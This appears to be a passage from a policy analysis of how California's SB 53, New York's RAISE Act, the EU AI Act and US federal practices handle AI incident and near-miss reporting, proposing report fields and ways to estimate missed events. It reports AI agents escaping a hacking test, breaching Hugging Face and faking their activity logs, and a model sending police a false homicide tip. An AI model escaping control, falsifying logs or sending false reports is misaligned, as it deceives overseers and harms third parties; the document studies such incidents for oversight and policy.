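California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly,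 amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

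Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Writing in July, they thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI and that a test of hacking skill was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, but they doubted that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The case for deception is stronger since the hearing, because the outside investigators reported on 26 August that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The catastrophic-risk requirement is still the main obstacle.

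Arnold and Llerena also criticise the law's order of events. A developer does not have to report until it has established that a model was deceptive and that the risk has risen, but officials need the report to judge both.

OpenAI's three warnings were further from the reporting threshold than the breach was. To report the scanning of 27 June, for example, the company would have had to conclude that misbehaviour in a hacking exam had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, yet its on-call staff had just advised that the exam did not need to stop.

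The warnings might have reached the state through one other requirement in SB 53. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. But a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such duties can reward companies for assessing less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition. *New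 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act lets a new state office make rules, which could at least clarify what counts as an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, including five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, developers should also report data on near misses connected with a serious incident, so authorities could have received OpenAI's warnings as background to a report on the breach, but too late to prevent it. The Act may not cover the warnings at all, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach,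 but GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons.

The voluntary federal practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are the only current rules that clearly cover the warnings. An agent that reaches the internet from a closed test has compromised its operator's controls, so the May sighting was already a control incident under the US definition, not just a near miss. The ten practices include notifying the government and scoring the severity of near misses as well as incidents. The agencies leave a common scale to future work.

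| Rules | OpenAI's three warnings | The breach | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| New York, from 2027 | Almost certainly not | Doubtful | Yes |
| EU | Probably only as background to a later report | OpenAI notified the authorities | The Act is, the code is voluntary |
| US federal practices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kara's proposal | Depends on the definition of a near miss | Yes | It would be |

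Kara's proposal depends heavily on the definition of a near miss. If it is an event that could foreseeably have led to serious harm, somebody has to judge what was foreseeable, and on 27 June the people who had to make that judgement saw no reason to stop. If the duty covers any loss of control, they only have to notice that an agent has escaped. The second definition would produce far more reports, but developers could submit most of them as periodic totals and write individual reports only for agents that leave the company's network or take over a system. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports.

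California may soon change its reporting threshold. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. OpenAI has also asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. For near misses, the most useful change would be to restore reporting categories that don't depend on harm. The state would then have to decide how to sort the reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count this among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

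### How collecting reports changes them

The number of near misses that reach a regulator depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{events} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share of those reported}$$

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 near misses in a year, detects 20 per cent of them and reports half of those. The regulator receives 100 reports. The next year the developer has 600 near misses, but with better monitoring it detects 60 per cent of them, and it again reports half of those. The regulator now receives 180 reports, 80 per cent more than the year before, even though near misses have fallen by 40 per cent.

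Something like this probably caused the tenfold rise in aviation reports to NASA, and it is likely to happen with AI as developers improve their monitors.

Fear of liability discourages disclosure. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation. The investigation may be justified, but it gives other companies a reason not to disclose their own incidents. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

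Aviation reduces this fear by having NASA collect the reports and by waiving penalties for many honest mistakes. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* contrasts this with SAFE, a reporting scheme for AI companies that appeared a few weeks after the breach. Companies would report to the alliance behind the scheme and get no protection from enforcement. They would have to publish preliminary findings within 30 days, according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. These terms give a company with an embarrassing near miss little reason to join.

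Kara suggests trying safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly. Aviation's waiver excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version could similarly protect a developer that promptly reports an escaped agent, but not from the consequences of a break-in. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which helps protect trade secrets but doesn't guarantee leniency for developers that report.

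A duty to report and protection from punishment can go together. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report near misses and promised that they could do so confidentially and without penalty. Failing to report remained an offence. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 (Nørbjerg, 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*). Flying had almost certainly not become three times as dangerous, so most of the extra events must have been happening before without anyone reporting them. This is some evidence that people can report candidly when reporting is mandatory, though it comes from one small country, and the reporters were individuals rather than companies with lawyers.

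Fear explains only part of under-reporting. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the cases of patient harm that doctors had identified in medical records. Staff had not regarded most of the missing cases as reportable. Immunity would not have helped with those, but a clear list of reportable events might have. The Forum is therefore right to ask for precise definitions when writing a duty to report, but the need for them is not much of an argument against having one.

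Counts also become less reliable once somebody uses them as a target. If customers or regulators rank developers by their number of near misses, the easiest way to move up is to report fewer. Texas City had a milder version of this problem, where staff kept some incidents to themselves for fear of the consequences. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. A regulator can weaken this incentive by penalising companies for hiding events rather than for having them.

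It can also ask for evidence of how much a developer's monitoring misses. Suppose that one monitor finds 60 escapes, a second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second monitor caught half of what the first one found, so if the two are independent, the first probably caught about 60 per cent of the total, because it found 30 of the second one's 50. The estimated total is

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

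Together the monitors found 80, so about 20 escaped both. If the monitors share blind spots, the true number is higher.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from every organisation involved in deploying a model, including those that build it into products.

#### Two months late

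Reporting deadlines also do little to speed up disclosure when a developer is slow to notice an incident. Claude Haiku sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic noticed only in late September. California and New York both start their deadlines when the developer discovers an incident or learns the relevant facts, so even a law that covered the tip would have allowed Anthropic to report it in October. The police could not have reported the incident either, since their system had filed the message as spam and nothing had led anyone to check whether an AI had sent it.

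Delays like this make recent months look safer than they were. A count of AI near misses at the end of August would have left out the tip and every other summer event that nobody had yet found. A report therefore needs both the date of the event and the date of its discovery. Analysts can then use past delays to estimate how many recent events are still undiscovered.

A duty to search logs regularly might have helped with the tip, though a shorter deadline would not have. The duty would also reduce the temptation not to look, which exists under any law that counts the deadline from discovery.

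### What a useful report would contain

California's report form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. That is enough for officials to learn that something happened, but not enough to help them predict anything. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a standard set of components for mandatory reports. Arnold and Llerena would ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressure the task created, and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before.

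A report needs at least five more fields before anyone can use it for prediction. Here is what they would hold for the police tip:

| Field | The false police tip |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | How many web pages Anthropic gave the model, and on how many it submitted a form |
| Safeguards that failed and held | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and Anthropic's checks missed the message for about two months. The police spam filter held |
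| Severity if every safeguard had failed | Detectives follow an invented lead in a homicide case |
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5, with the instructions and tools it had |
| Follow-up | What Anthropic changed, and whether the model submitted false information again |

Dividing the number of near misses by the number of runs gives a rate. Only comparable runs should be counted, because a developer could make any rate look small by including millions of sessions in which the agent could not have misbehaved.

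The list of safeguards lets an analyst estimate how close the event came to disaster, as nuclear regulators do. For each safeguard that held, the report should give its measured failure rate or state that the rate is unknown. It should also identify any protection the developer did not plan. Anthropic had no control over the spam filter and could not count on the next recipient having one.

People disagree about how bad an event could have been, so at least two people should rate its potential severity separately, and the report should include all their ratings. They should do this before they know whether anything worse followed, so that hindsight doesn't raise their estimates.

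The version field should include the model's instructions, tools, safeguards and token budget as well as its name, because the same model can behave very differently with different instructions and software. Readers can then tell whether a later near miss involved the same system or only the same model.

Current law handles the follow-up field worst. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to. If amendments are optional, developers and regulators will mostly return to the cases that ended badly, and the other reports will stay as first filed. Developers should instead update every report on fixed dates, such as 30 and 180 days later, even if nothing has happened. They should also record whether anyone stopped the activity, so that a useful alarm isn't mistaken for a false one.
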